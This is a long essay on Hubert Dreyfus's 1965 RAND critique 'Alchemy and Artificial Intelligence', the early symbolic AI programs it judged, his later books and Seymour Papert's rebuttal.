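# Hubert Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" and the early AI successes that did not scale

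## The early programs, the predictions and the comparison with alchemy

In December 1965, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of about ninety pages by the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus reviewed roughly the first ten years of artificial intelligence (AI) research and concluded that the field had stalled. He argued that the early programs had worked because their tasks were simple, and that their success gave no reason to expect machines with general intelligence. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had some real results and mistook them for steps toward making gold. He later expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

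The field Dreyfus criticized got its name at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Most of its early work was what people now call symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules their programmers write. Some researchers also wanted their programs to solve problems by the same steps people use, an aim known as cognitive simulation. Its leading practitioners, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, are the paper's main targets.

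### How RAND came to publish it

In the early 1960s Dreyfus was a junior philosophy teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a follower of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that understanding rests on a background of shared practices and skills. Some of his students also studied with Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory, and according to Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I.* (1985), they told Dreyfus that the philosophy of mind he taught was out of date. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) remembered them taunting him that philosophers had sat in their armchairs for two thousand years without understanding intelligence, and that the laboratory was now succeeding. Such a success would have meant that his own school of philosophy was wrong.

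Stuart Dreyfus worked at RAND as a computer specialist, and through him RAND took on his brother Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. Hubert dated the invitation to 1963. The paper grew out of an informal talk he gave at RAND in August 1964.

RAND issued the report more than a year later. The philosopher Philip Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, writes that Dreyfus finished it in 1964, that Newell and Simon criticized it vigorously, and that RAND released it the next year over their objections. Paul Armer, who had brought Dreyfus in and had expected an impartial assessment, held the paper back for a time before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it. The text changed in the meantime, since the deadlines in the printed version are counted from 1965. RAND published it as P-3244, in a series it reproduced as a courtesy to its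 staff, with a note on the first page that the views were Dreyfus's own.

### Simon's forecasts and the problem of search

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" opens with a talk Simon gave in November 1957. He said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

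The chess prediction shows the obstacle most clearly. If a player has about 30 legal moves and the opponent has about 30 replies to each, looking one move ahead for each side means examining 30 × 30 = 900 sequences. Looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 810,000, and three means 729 million. In general, b options at each step give b to the power n sequences after n steps. Dreyfus called this exponential growth, and it soon produces too many sequences for any program to examine them all.

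Newell and Simon's answer was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that lets a program examine only the promising possibilities. A rule that kept just three of the 30 moves at every step would cut those 729 million sequences to 729, but the winning move may be among the 27 discarded. A program that never examines queen sacrifices avoids a great deal of work but will miss the rare one that wins. Newell's first suggestion, in 1955, was to have the machine look for queen sacrifices occasionally, at random. Dreyfus objected that a good player looks for them when the position makes them relevant, and nobody had found a rule for identifying such positions. He wrote that every heuristic then in use either excluded some possibly good moves or left the growth in the number of sequences unchecked. Simon was confident that chess masters used better heuristics, and that researchers could extract them by studying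 what players said while thinking aloud.

### Success and stalling in four fields

The two forecasts about chess and mathematics still had two years left, and Dreyfus admitted that it was too early for a definitive test. He examined the field's progress toward them, dividing its work into games, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition.

Dreyfus thought the work on games was perhaps the most impressive of all. By 1955 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that played a fairly interesting game, and after several improvements, including a routine for learning, it beat a former Connecticut champion. The program searched the tree of moves to a depth that varied with the position, scored the results on a set of measures and picked a move. It could follow all the possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves without pruning the tree, because checkers has only two kinds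 of moves, captures are compulsory and the pieces block one another.

The record in chess was much worse. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 computer played two full-board games that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw called passable for an amateur. In 1958 the three men described a more elaborate program of their own, which they said was not yet fully debugged but was good in the opening. That year they also announced that fulfilling the forecasts about mathematics and music would need only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

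Dreyfus was at his most sarcastic about the next few years of computer chess. At a philosophy symposium in 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener said that chess machines could answer master play with the textbook moves up to some point in the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines already played well. Meanwhile, the Newell, Shaw and Simon program was losing the few games on record. In its last official match, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Simon's next publication on chess, in 1962, described a different program, which looked for difficult winning combinations at the end of a game. It considered only lines in which every move gave check, which leaves the opponent very few replies. Dreyfus complained that the article mentioned this restriction without stressing it and wrongly implied that similar rules would explain how masters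 play the middle game.

One lost game is weak evidence about a field, particularly when the program's makers had said that it still had bugs. But Newell's assessment in 1963 was close to Dreyfus's. He judged that the Los Alamos, IBM and Newell–Shaw–Simon programs all played at about the same mediocre level. Dreyfus summed up nine years of chess programming as a move from playing poorly on a small board to playing poorly on a full-sized one. Brey, by contrast, says that chess programs improved almost every year after 1956. Dreyfus had no scale of playing strength with which to dispute such a claim, only a handful of games and the programmers' remarks about them.

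The first success in problem solving was the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that in 1957 proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It worked by trial and error, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb borrowed from human thinking. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus considered this the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem-proving. He thought it counted against Newell and Simon, because in such a simple formal system a mechanical procedure is sufficient and heuristics only hinder it. A less hostile reader could take the same result as evidence that the field was moving quickly, since one program had overtaken another within a few years. Dreyfus expected more progress of this kind but denied that it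 had any bearing on harder kinds of problem.

The General Problem Solver, which came two years after the Logic Theorist, used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference, applied an operation that reduced it, and repeated the process. It could solve the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Dreyfus quoted Newell and Simon's careful statement that the program was a good first approximation to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. He added that Simon soon gave way to larger claims, writing that intuition and judgment were beginning to lose their mystery.

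That sequence is wrong according to Dreyfus's own bibliography, which dates the bolder paper to February 1961 and the careful one to April. In this instance at least, the record does not show the drift from caution to enthusiasm that he saw in it. His other evidence is better, since it rests on a review Newell gave in December 1962 of the difficulties of organizing such programs. Newell conceded that most were, to some extent, unsolved, and Dreyfus found no later report of progress on them.

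Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959 proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a theorem known as the *pons asinorum*, without drawing any extra lines. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the remaining angles must match too. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote in a review that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice this proof. Dreyfus looked it up and found it credited to Pappus, around AD 300. Gelernter predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. This had not happened by the end of 1963, and Dreyfus knew of no more striking case of an early success that nobody had followed up.

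Dreyfus called the failure of machine translation "the most unequivocal", and translation research had also cost the most. By 1954 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had built a mechanical dictionary, a program that replaced each word of one language with a word of another. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. The work led to a better understanding of how complicated grammar and meaning are, but it did not produce a mechanical translator. Oettinger's 1963 list of unsolved problems included choosing the right word from its context and finding the one grammatical structure that a human reader sees at once. His laboratory stopped working on Russian and turned to English syntax.

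Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had surveyed the field, gave an explanation of the early optimism that Dreyfus applied to AI as a whole. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and supposed that a working system was near. Bar-Hillel wrote that the problems solved were "many but just the simplest ones", and that the few remaining were very hard. If the easy problems are always solved first, the number solved is a poor measure of how much work remains. This explanation does not depend on a theory of the mind, and it is the part of Dreyfus's case that a sceptical engineer could accept most readily.

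Pattern recognition came last because Dreyfus thought the other three fields depended on it. A chess player has to see which part of the board matters, and a reader has to recognize a word in varying type. Researchers had done good work in the field, including an MIT Lincoln Laboratory program that transcribed hand-sent Morse code and other programs that learned to recognize hand-printed letters of different sizes and at different angles. For most of the letter-recognition programs, though, a programmer had to decide which features the machine should test for. Dreyfus acknowledged that a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler partly overcame this restriction by generating and evaluating its own tests.

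In August 1957 Edwin Reifler, a translation researcher, predicted that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance, but no such machine arrived. Bar-Hillel quoted this prediction in 1959 as an example of over-optimism and gave five years as the best estimate he knew of for a reliable and versatile reader. In 1963 Oettinger could foresee only machines for very uniform material, such as ordinary typewritten pages. Dreyfus pointed out that a flight to the moon was still science fiction when Bar-Hillel made his estimate, and that the moon project was well under way by 1965.

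Dreyfus saw a general pattern in these fields, in which early, dramatic success on simple tasks, or poor work on complex ones, was followed by diminishing returns and disenchantment. This description fits chess and translation well but pattern recognition badly, because by his own account that field had no simple early successes. Brey counts STUDENT, a 1964 program that solved algebra problems stated in English, among the breakthroughs of the time, but Dreyfus's review of the four fields does not mention it. He would probably have grouped it with the program that answered questions about baseball in a drastically restricted vocabulary and grammar, which he discussed in a footnote as an example of how little could pass for progress.

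Dreyfus insisted that he was judging the field only by the expectations of the people working in it, and by that standard its failures are plain. But a field can miss all its deadlines and still advance. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT researcher Seymour Papert denied that progress had stalled.

### Quicksilver, gold and the man in the tree

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, on that definition, people had been making progress toward the moon ever since somebody first climbed a tree. Dreyfus, who later acknowledged that the joke was his brother's, linked it with what Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that if a first step goes in the right direction, more steps of the same kind will reach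 the goal.

Dreyfus offered two ways to interpret diminishing returns in AI research. The research might be like accelerating a body toward the speed of light, where each gain takes more energy than the last but further progress is always possible. Or it might be like climbing a tree to get to the moon, where progress is quick and real until the climber reaches the top of the tree.

The last pages use the alchemists as a historical example of the tree analogy. They could distil quicksilver, the liquid metal mercury, from what looked like dirt, and this real success encouraged several hundred years of attempts to turn lead into gold. But heating the ore only frees a metal that is already in it, whereas turning lead into gold means changing one element into another, which no chemical process can do. Success at the first task was no evidence about the second, however similar the two looked.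 Dreyfus said the same of the Logic Theorist and the checkers program. They showed that a computer could do tasks that break down into definite steps and leave few enough possibilities to search, but they were no evidence of whether it could understand a sentence.

Dreyfus made this point with a parody. Feigenbaum and Feldman had written that existing programs stood at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, an idea they took from Armer, and that the important thing was to keep moving toward the human level. They added that nobody had produced any evidence, argument or theorem showing an insurmountable hurdle on the way. Dreyfus kept their sentences but changed the nouns, so that a fifteenth-century alchemist spoke of a continuum of substances and looked forward to the philosopher's stone, which could change one element into another. The alchemist answers "None whatever," the same words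 Feigenbaum and Feldman had used, to the question of whether there is any reason to think the stone will stay hidden forever.

The parody undermines the argument it copies. If the lack of an impossibility proof would have justified the alchemist's confidence just as well, it cannot justify much. But the parody does not show that AI researchers were in the alchemist's position. To show that, Dreyfus needed a reason to think that playing checkers and understanding language differ in kind, as distilling and transmuting do. Missed deadlines are not such a reason, because researchers would also have missed them if the path from checkers to language were continuous but long and hard. Dreyfus believed he had a reason, and he spent most of the paper arguing that digital computers completely lacked certain human ways of handling information.

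For the short term he recommended cooperation between people and machines. He thought a chess player who could pick out the interesting part of the board and leave a machine to count through the variations would be a formidable opponent. He saw nothing that could be done directly to build machines that were intelligent in their own right. He granted that no one could refute people who preferred some concrete results to none, since researchers can always find grounds for continuing work that has had an early success.

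Dreyfus ends the comparison by conceding that the alchemists' goal was attainable. Three hundred years later, he wrote, "we did get gold from lead", and people had touched the moon as well. But researchers succeeded only after they gave up working at the alchemical level and turned to chemistry, then to the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus likewise did not rule out a thinking machine. He argued that digital computers carrying out separate, definite operations were the wrong level to work at, and that success would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

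## Dreyfus's position: why the early successes would not extend to general intelligence

Dreyfus argued that playing checkers and understanding language differ in kind. To support this, he looked at how people cope when a task offers too many possibilities to search. He thought they relied on three ways of handling information that no program had, and that the early programs had succeeded only at tasks that required none of the three.

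### The rook, the operators and the pen

The chess example comes from Newell and Simon's own records of people thinking aloud. A player remarks that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and win the rook. Dreyfus called this second stage "counting out", which a computer can do. He was more interested in the opening remark. Nothing in the record shows the player checking each enemy piece in turn to find the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, and this player still had many to consider after he noticed the rook.

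Dreyfus attributed this noticing to fringe consciousness, a term he took from the psychologist William James for awareness of cues that guide attention without being examined one by one. People are aware of a ticking clock in this way, and notice it only when it stops. In chess, cues from all over the board make one area look promising or dangerous, and the player "zeroes in" on it before he starts counting out moves.

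Simon would have answered that the player had already searched the board unconsciously, using good heuristics. Dreyfus replied that if this unconscious search is fast and accurate, it is odd for the player to switch to slow, conscious counting as soon as he has found the rook. If it is inaccurate, he gains nothing by doing the same thing consciously. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chess players only search. But the player could notice the rook through a different process that a computer could also carry out, and Dreyfus needed more arguments to rule that out.

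His example from problem solving is about essence/accident discrimination, his term for seeing which features of a problem matter before any search begins. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a program that planned logic proofs. It had twelve operators, or permitted ways of rewriting an expression. They classed eight as "essential" because these make large changes, such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and the other four as "inessential" because these make small ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program ignored every feature that only the inessential operators affect, solved the simpler problem, and used the solution as a plan for the original one.

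Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the operators themselves before the program started, and this was the part that took insight. The example does not rule out a machine doing the sorting, since a program could conceivably measure how much each operator changes an expression, but somebody would still have had to decide that the size of the change was worth measuring.

The example from language is Bar-Hillel's story about Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story ends with the sentence "The box was in the pen." English readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary lists both meanings and the grammar allows both, so the reader has to know something about the sizes of things. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out which meaning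 was intended. He dismissed the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical", because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. Dreyfus added that even a finite list would be far too long to search every time a word had two meanings.

Dreyfus also thought that people never make meanings fully precise, only as precise as the situation requires. He called this ability ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who may be a mile away. Neither listener could state the distance exactly, but both know it well enough to do what the speaker wants. Dreyfus thought that recognizing complicated patterns required all three abilities together. A person can identify an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one, without any list of features that all Cézannes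 share.

### Endless facts, endless plans and the meaning of "danger"

Dreyfus first described a difference between people and the programs of 1965. He then tried to show that better programming could not remove it, because a program without the three human abilities would run into one of three contradictions.

Dreyfus granted that a machine restricted to the facts a bettor usually considers, such as a horse's age, jockey and past performance, might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A machine that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish its calculation, and one that excluded some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Sampling the excluded facts at random would not help, because the programmer would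 first have to list them, and no complete list exists outside a closed system like chess. The difficulty is real, but Dreyfus gave people too much credit. Most bettors would miss the goldenrod too, and he did not explain how anyone keeps an infinity of facts on the fringe of consciousness.

Dreyfus argued that planning leads to a regress. If a program needs a plan to identify the essential operations, and a second program writes that plan, the second program also needs a way to identify what is essential, and so on until a programmer steps in. He thought people avoid this regress because they start from needs. They have a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and often discover what they wanted only when some action relieves that feeling.

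Dreyfus did not think that learning could stop the regress, since learning from past cases already requires a sense of what mattered in them. He gave little argument for this, and Uhr and Vossler's pattern-recognition program already found some of the relevant features itself. Papert complained that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could, and the complaint fits this passage.

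The third contradiction comes from circular definitions. Feigenbaum and Feldman had remarked that a chess programmer would have to specify the meaning of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks and defends it, whether capturing it would expose a check or allow a forced mate, who is ahead and who has the initiative. The definitions of these things eventually refer back to pieces in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a program must either use a crude definition and play badly, or use a complete one and get stuck in a loop. A human player makes "danger" only as definite as the next move requires. But a program can also stop before its definition is complete. Mathematicians often calculate quantities that depend on one another by guessing all of them, then correcting the guesses in turn until the answer is good enough.

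### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus used these arguments to divide intelligent activity into four areas. He accused his opponents of treating them as one continuum, which made success in the easy areas look like progress in the others.

| Area | What the activity is like | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context are irrelevant; people learn it by repetition | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Yes |
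| Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody spells out; people learn it from examples | Everyday language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | No |
| Simple formal | The rules are explicit and the calculation is manageable | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, elementary logic, reading a typed page | Yes, with more progress to come |
| Complex formal | The rules are explicit but the possibilities are too many to enumerate | Chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | Only to a small extent |

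The line between checkers and chess is the least secure of Dreyfus's distinctions. He admitted that simple and complex formal systems need not differ absolutely, and that chess could in principle be calculated to the end. The difference in degree became a difference in kind only "in practice", because the number of positions to search grows exponentially. How soon that growth makes the search impractical depends on the machine's speed and the quality of the program's heuristics. His argument about chess was therefore a forecast about engineering, and his claim to have found a limit in principle rested on the non-formal area.

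### The concession about the brain

The paper's weakest step comes just before the three contradictions. Dreyfus accepted that the brain very probably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry. If it does, someone could in principle write down the equations that describe it, and a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve them and reproduce whatever the brain does.

He denied that this helped his opponents. They held what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate steps. But a brain need not go through the steps of a program that simulates it, just as a chemical solution settles into equilibrium without solving the equations that describe it. The simulating computer would be processing facts about chemicals, not the facts the person was thinking about. This is a sound reply to Newell and Simon's psychology, but not to someone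 who only wants an intelligent machine, since a computer that reproduced a chess player's brain would still find the undefended rook.

Dreyfus ruled out simulating the brain's chemical reactions for practical reasons: nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. Both claims were reasonable in 1965, but they describe the knowledge and machines of the day. If a digital computer could simulate a brain even in principle, then endless facts, regresses and circular definitions are at most limits on one way of programming computers, not on digital computers as such. The paper also does not discuss the options between simulating every chemical reaction and writing rules by hand, such as simulating simplified nerve cells.

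Dreyfus's wording about how near the boundary is becomes firmer through the paper. On page 64 he says the slowdown in research suggests that the boundary "may be near". On page 65 he proposes to show that a boundary exists, "near or far off". By page 84 he says current difficulties suggest that it "is near". Between pages 65 and 84 he uses the three contradictions to argue only that a boundary exists, so the slowdown is his only evidence that it is near.

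Dreyfus's argument is much stronger as a claim about symbolic AI alone. Nearly everyone he criticized was working on symbolic AI, and the concession about the brain does not affect this narrower claim. But he did not limit himself to it, and wrote that the digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition".

### *What Computers Can't Do*

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) replaced the associationist assumption with four others. He argued that each was only a hypothesis, though researchers took it for granted.

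The biological assumption is that the brain works by on/off switches, as a digital computer does. Its main support was that a nerve cell either fires or does not. Dreyfus answered that the rate of firing, which varies continuously, might carry the information. He added that even a digital brain might be a vast network of randomly connected cells, like the perceptrons that some researchers had built. He wrote that a computer can simulate such a network, but that the simulation is "in no sense a heuristic program". With this remark, Dreyfus closed part of the gap in the 1965 paper, but he also admitted that there was another way to program a digital computer.

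According to the psychological assumption, the mind follows rules like those of a computer program, however the brain works. Newell and Simon said that their General Problem Solver completely explained one person's behavior on a logic task, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". In one, the person realized that a step would undo an earlier one and went back to correct it, but nothing in the program corresponded to that. Dreyfus asked what people would have thought of Galileo if he had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. The comparison is unfair to a young science, as Dreyfus partly acknowledged by discussing the anomalies that physicists tolerate. He argued more convincingly that Newell and Simon treated the exceptions as minor because they already assumed that thinking was a program, then cited the programs as evidence for that assumption.

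The epistemological assumption is weaker and harder to refute. Under this assumption, people may not follow rules, but rules can still describe all their intelligent behavior, and a computer could use those rules to reproduce it. Dreyfus's example is a cyclist, who keeps his balance by shifting his weight. An observer could describe the result as riding along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but this rule does not explain how the cyclist does it.

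Dreyfus doubted that such rules exist for the use of language. In a conversation about promising authors, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense, though listeners recognize it as odd. A machine with rules about which objects fit into which pens could not interpret the sentence, because an idea has no size. Its programmer could add a rule for odd uses, but speakers could break that rule too and still be understood. Following Wittgenstein, Dreyfus argued that every rule also needs a further rule for when to apply it. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot", which usually means spicy in a text about Mexican food, but not when the dish has just come out of the oven.

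Dreyfus recognized that the regress stops somewhere for computers too. A machine responds directly to a hole in a punched card, without a rule for interpreting it. That helps only if everything relevant to intelligent behavior consists of similarly definite facts that are independent of one another, which is the ontological assumption. Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited doubters to multiply these figures by ten. Dreyfus objected that no list of facts captures even a chair. Recognizing a chair means understanding how it relates to bodies that bend and get tired, and to the custom of having furniture, and he thought none of these could be isolated either.

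In the book, Dreyfus also tried to strengthen the weak step about simulating the brain. He cited H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass. Even a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for a billion years, would handle only about 4 × 10<sup>91</sup> bits. Bremermann argued that faster machines would not overcome exponential growth in search. Dreyfus suggested that the same limit might make simulating a brain physically impossible, but the figure doesn't support his case because he gave no estimate of how much calculation a brain would need.

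### The body and the situation

In a 1965 footnote, Dreyfus mentioned that the body might play a crucial part in intelligence, a view he credited to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, but he declined to defend it. The idea became central to the book. Oettinger, who wrote the preface, observed that Dreyfus ended up seeing computers as limited more by having no body than by having no mind. Dreyfus argued that people find themselves in situations where some things already matter to them, because they have bodies, skills and needs, rather than first taking in neutral facts and then giving them significance.

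Brey gives the example of a driver who has locked the keys in the car. The driver's goal might be to open the car, to get home or to keep an appointment. A wire hanger in the street is irrelevant until the driver thinks of breaking in. Much of the work of solving a problem like this is deciding what the problem is, but the General Problem Solver received problems that were already defined.

Brey is less persuaded about the body. He finds it unclear whether Dreyfus thought that intelligence cannot exist without a body or only that it cannot develop without one. The first claim is implausible for abstract reasoning, since people who lose limbs or become paralyzed can still do it. The second is easier to defend, because children's first words and numbers are closely tied to things they see and handle. Neither claim rules out an intelligent robot. Dreyfus himself saw no reason in principle against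 building an artificial agent with a body, provided its components were sufficiently like those of a human being, but he doubted that a digital computer could control one.

### Later editions and neural networks

The second edition, in 1979, extended the assessment of symbolic AI to 1978. The third, which Brey describes as substantially revised, came out in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Between these editions, Dreyfus had to take a position on a kind of AI that did not depend on hand-written rules.

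Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), thought that the original argument had won. Around 1970 researchers had turned to "microworlds", small artificial domains such as a table of blocks, which they hoped to combine gradually into something like the real world. The brothers argued that this could not work, because business or the theater makes sense only against a background of ordinary life that everyone already shares. By the mid-1970s the field had run into what it called the commonsense knowledge problem. Minsky, who in 1967 had predicted a substantial solution to AI within a generation, told a reporter in 1982 that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The brothers write that his mood had changed in five years, but the two statements are fifteen years apart.

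Neural networks appealed to the brothers because building one does not require a theory of the task. Training on examples adjusts the many numerical weights that determine a network's behavior. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on family relationships, a few of its units corresponded roughly to features people use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no such interpretation. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that the success of such networks might show that people also behave intelligently without a theory of the world. But they expected little of the approach, and thought it might just be "getting a deserved chance to fail".

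The Dreyfus brothers doubted that neural networks would generalize as people do. A trained network should treat new cases like old ones of the same type, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same type. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say either that it failed to generalize or that it was using a different definition of the type. Designers avoid this problem by building the network so that it can reach only the generalizations they consider reasonable. The brothers replied that such a network has the designer's intelligence for that one context and no common sense for others. This repeats the earlier complaint about the "essential" operators, but applies it to a program that learns. They suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain to generalize as people do, and that to learn from its own experience it would also need human desires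 and emotions, and a body that can be hurt.

This was a large change from 1965. Neural networks run on digital computers, so the digital computer was no longer the obstacle. The brothers still required a machine to share the human sense of relevance, and they conjectured that only something very like a human being could acquire it. They gave no argument that a large enough supply of examples could not teach it to a machine.

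In 2012 Dreyfus applied Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy to people who were waiting for the "singularity", when they hoped technology would free them from aging and death. He wrote that calling an early result a first step assumes that there is a successful last step. He added that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI, or that AI was even possible. This goes further than the fallacy supports. Pointing out the fallacy shows only that early success is not a reason to expect more. To give a reason to expect failure, Dreyfus still needed his arguments about context, bodies and needs.

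## The AI researchers' position, and how the paper was received

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long reply in a January 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He went through the RAND paper and two articles that Dreyfus had published in 1967, often sentence by sentence. The memo is an unfinished and very angry draft. Papert called Dreyfus's conclusions banal and wrote that taxi drivers and his own maiden aunt Agatha held them just as firmly. But he cared about Dreyfus's arguments because many people were praising them without checking them.

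### Three claims and Papert's answers

Papert found three separate claims in Dreyfus's work: that there is a limit to what digital computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that existing programs were already close to that limit.

Papert thought Dreyfus's claim that computers face a limit was either trivial or too vague to assess. A computer cannot draw a round square, and no program can decide for every statement of predicate logic whether it is provable, but people cannot do these things either. Dreyfus made the limit apply only to machines by crediting people with access to an "infinity of facts". Papert called this the superhuman human fallacy, since real people also overlook things. He added that a limit at some unknown distance has no bearing on anyone's research.

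Dreyfus claimed that AI had stagnated, but he had not explained how he measured progress or how much progress would prove him wrong. His claim that AI was close to its limit depended on the claim of stagnation, so Papert thought it failed too.

### Methods that Dreyfus did not think of

The memo's best objection is that Dreyfus committed what Papert called the unthinkable fallacy. Dreyfus would consider the most obvious method, see that it failed, and conclude that the task was impossible. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950, writing that no amount of searching would entitle anyone to say that human behavior follows no laws.

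Dreyfus argued, for example, that a computer would take too long to search enormous lists. That would be true if the computer had to check the entries one by one from the start. A program can avoid this by keeping the list in alphabetical order, like a telephone directory, or by using hash-coding, which calculates where to look for an item from the item itself.

Dreyfus also applied his argument about circular definitions to words and their context. Papert replied that, by that reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since x depends on y and y depends on x. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1.

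Machines could already do some of the things Dreyfus had said they could not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would see them as equal, but Papert knew of programs that were subject to an illusion in the same direction. Dreyfus also wrote that a machine could not see a drawing of a transparent cube as facing one way and then the other. Papert answered that this would be trivial to do with Adolfo Guzman's program, which divided line drawings into solid objects.

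These replies show that Dreyfus had not proved his impossibility claims, but not that a computer could understand a story. The two equations specify exactly how x depends on y, but nobody could specify how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that dealt with speech, images or text. He also conceded that he could not show a machine recognizing family resemblances, which was Dreyfus's example. Nor did he have a program that could work out which kind of pen held Little John's toy box.

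Dreyfus later admitted much of this. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) wrote that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. He described his work since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that it would fail. He had come to suspect that common sense was a kind of know-how that facts and rules could not represent, but he had no argument for this until his brother Stuart studied how people acquire skills. Stuart argued that beginners at chess follow rules, whereas a grandmaster sees the right move at once, and that there is no reason to think the grandmaster still uses the beginner's rules.

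Critics answered that this only described how expertise feels. Newell and Simon, who held that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, wrote that the main evidence for their theory was that nobody had offered a specific alternative. They made the same mistake Papert had found in Dreyfus, since failing to think of an alternative is poor evidence that none exists.

### Old papers and slow robots

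Papert complained that Dreyfus drew almost entirely on early work that had appeared in anthologies and ignored people who worked within ten miles of him. These included Daniel Bobrow, who wrote the algebra program STUDENT, and Thomas Evans, whose program solved the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests. The field was little more than ten years old, so being a few years out of date mattered a great deal.

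This complaint is fairer as a criticism of the 1967 articles than of the RAND paper. STUDENT already existed in 1964, but Ross Quillian, another of the neighbors on Papert's list, did not issue his report on how a program might store word meanings until October 1966. Dreyfus's 1972 book included a chapter on work from 1962 to 1967, which covered all three men's programs, and he was no kinder to this work. Bobrow had said that STUDENT understood English. Dreyfus replied in a note that, in Bobrow's sense, a machine would understand English if someone told it "You are on" and it answered "Yes" to "Are you on?"

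Papert also thought Dreyfus mistook specialization for stagnation. He compared AI to aviation, whose first researchers built whole airplanes and flew them. By the 1960s, a metallurgist could make a fundamental contribution to aviation without being able to do either. AI was becoming specialized too, he argued, and an outsider who judged each project by how intelligent a machine it produced would see less and less progress.

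Papert's example was an MIT robot with an electronic eye and a mechanical arm. Dreyfus had noted that the robot took minutes to pick up a block and doubted that such a machine would ever be quick enough for ping-pong, a project that had been Papert's joke. According to Papert, the eye caused the delay, and the researchers had chosen it because it made their programs easy to write and change. They cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press, and the robot could already catch a ball.

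He replied similarly about machines that read print, which Dreyfus had compared unfavorably with the moon project. Several dozen kinds were on sale by 1968, and the remaining difficulty was making them cheaper than human transcribers. The moon project also had about 10,000 times the research budget.

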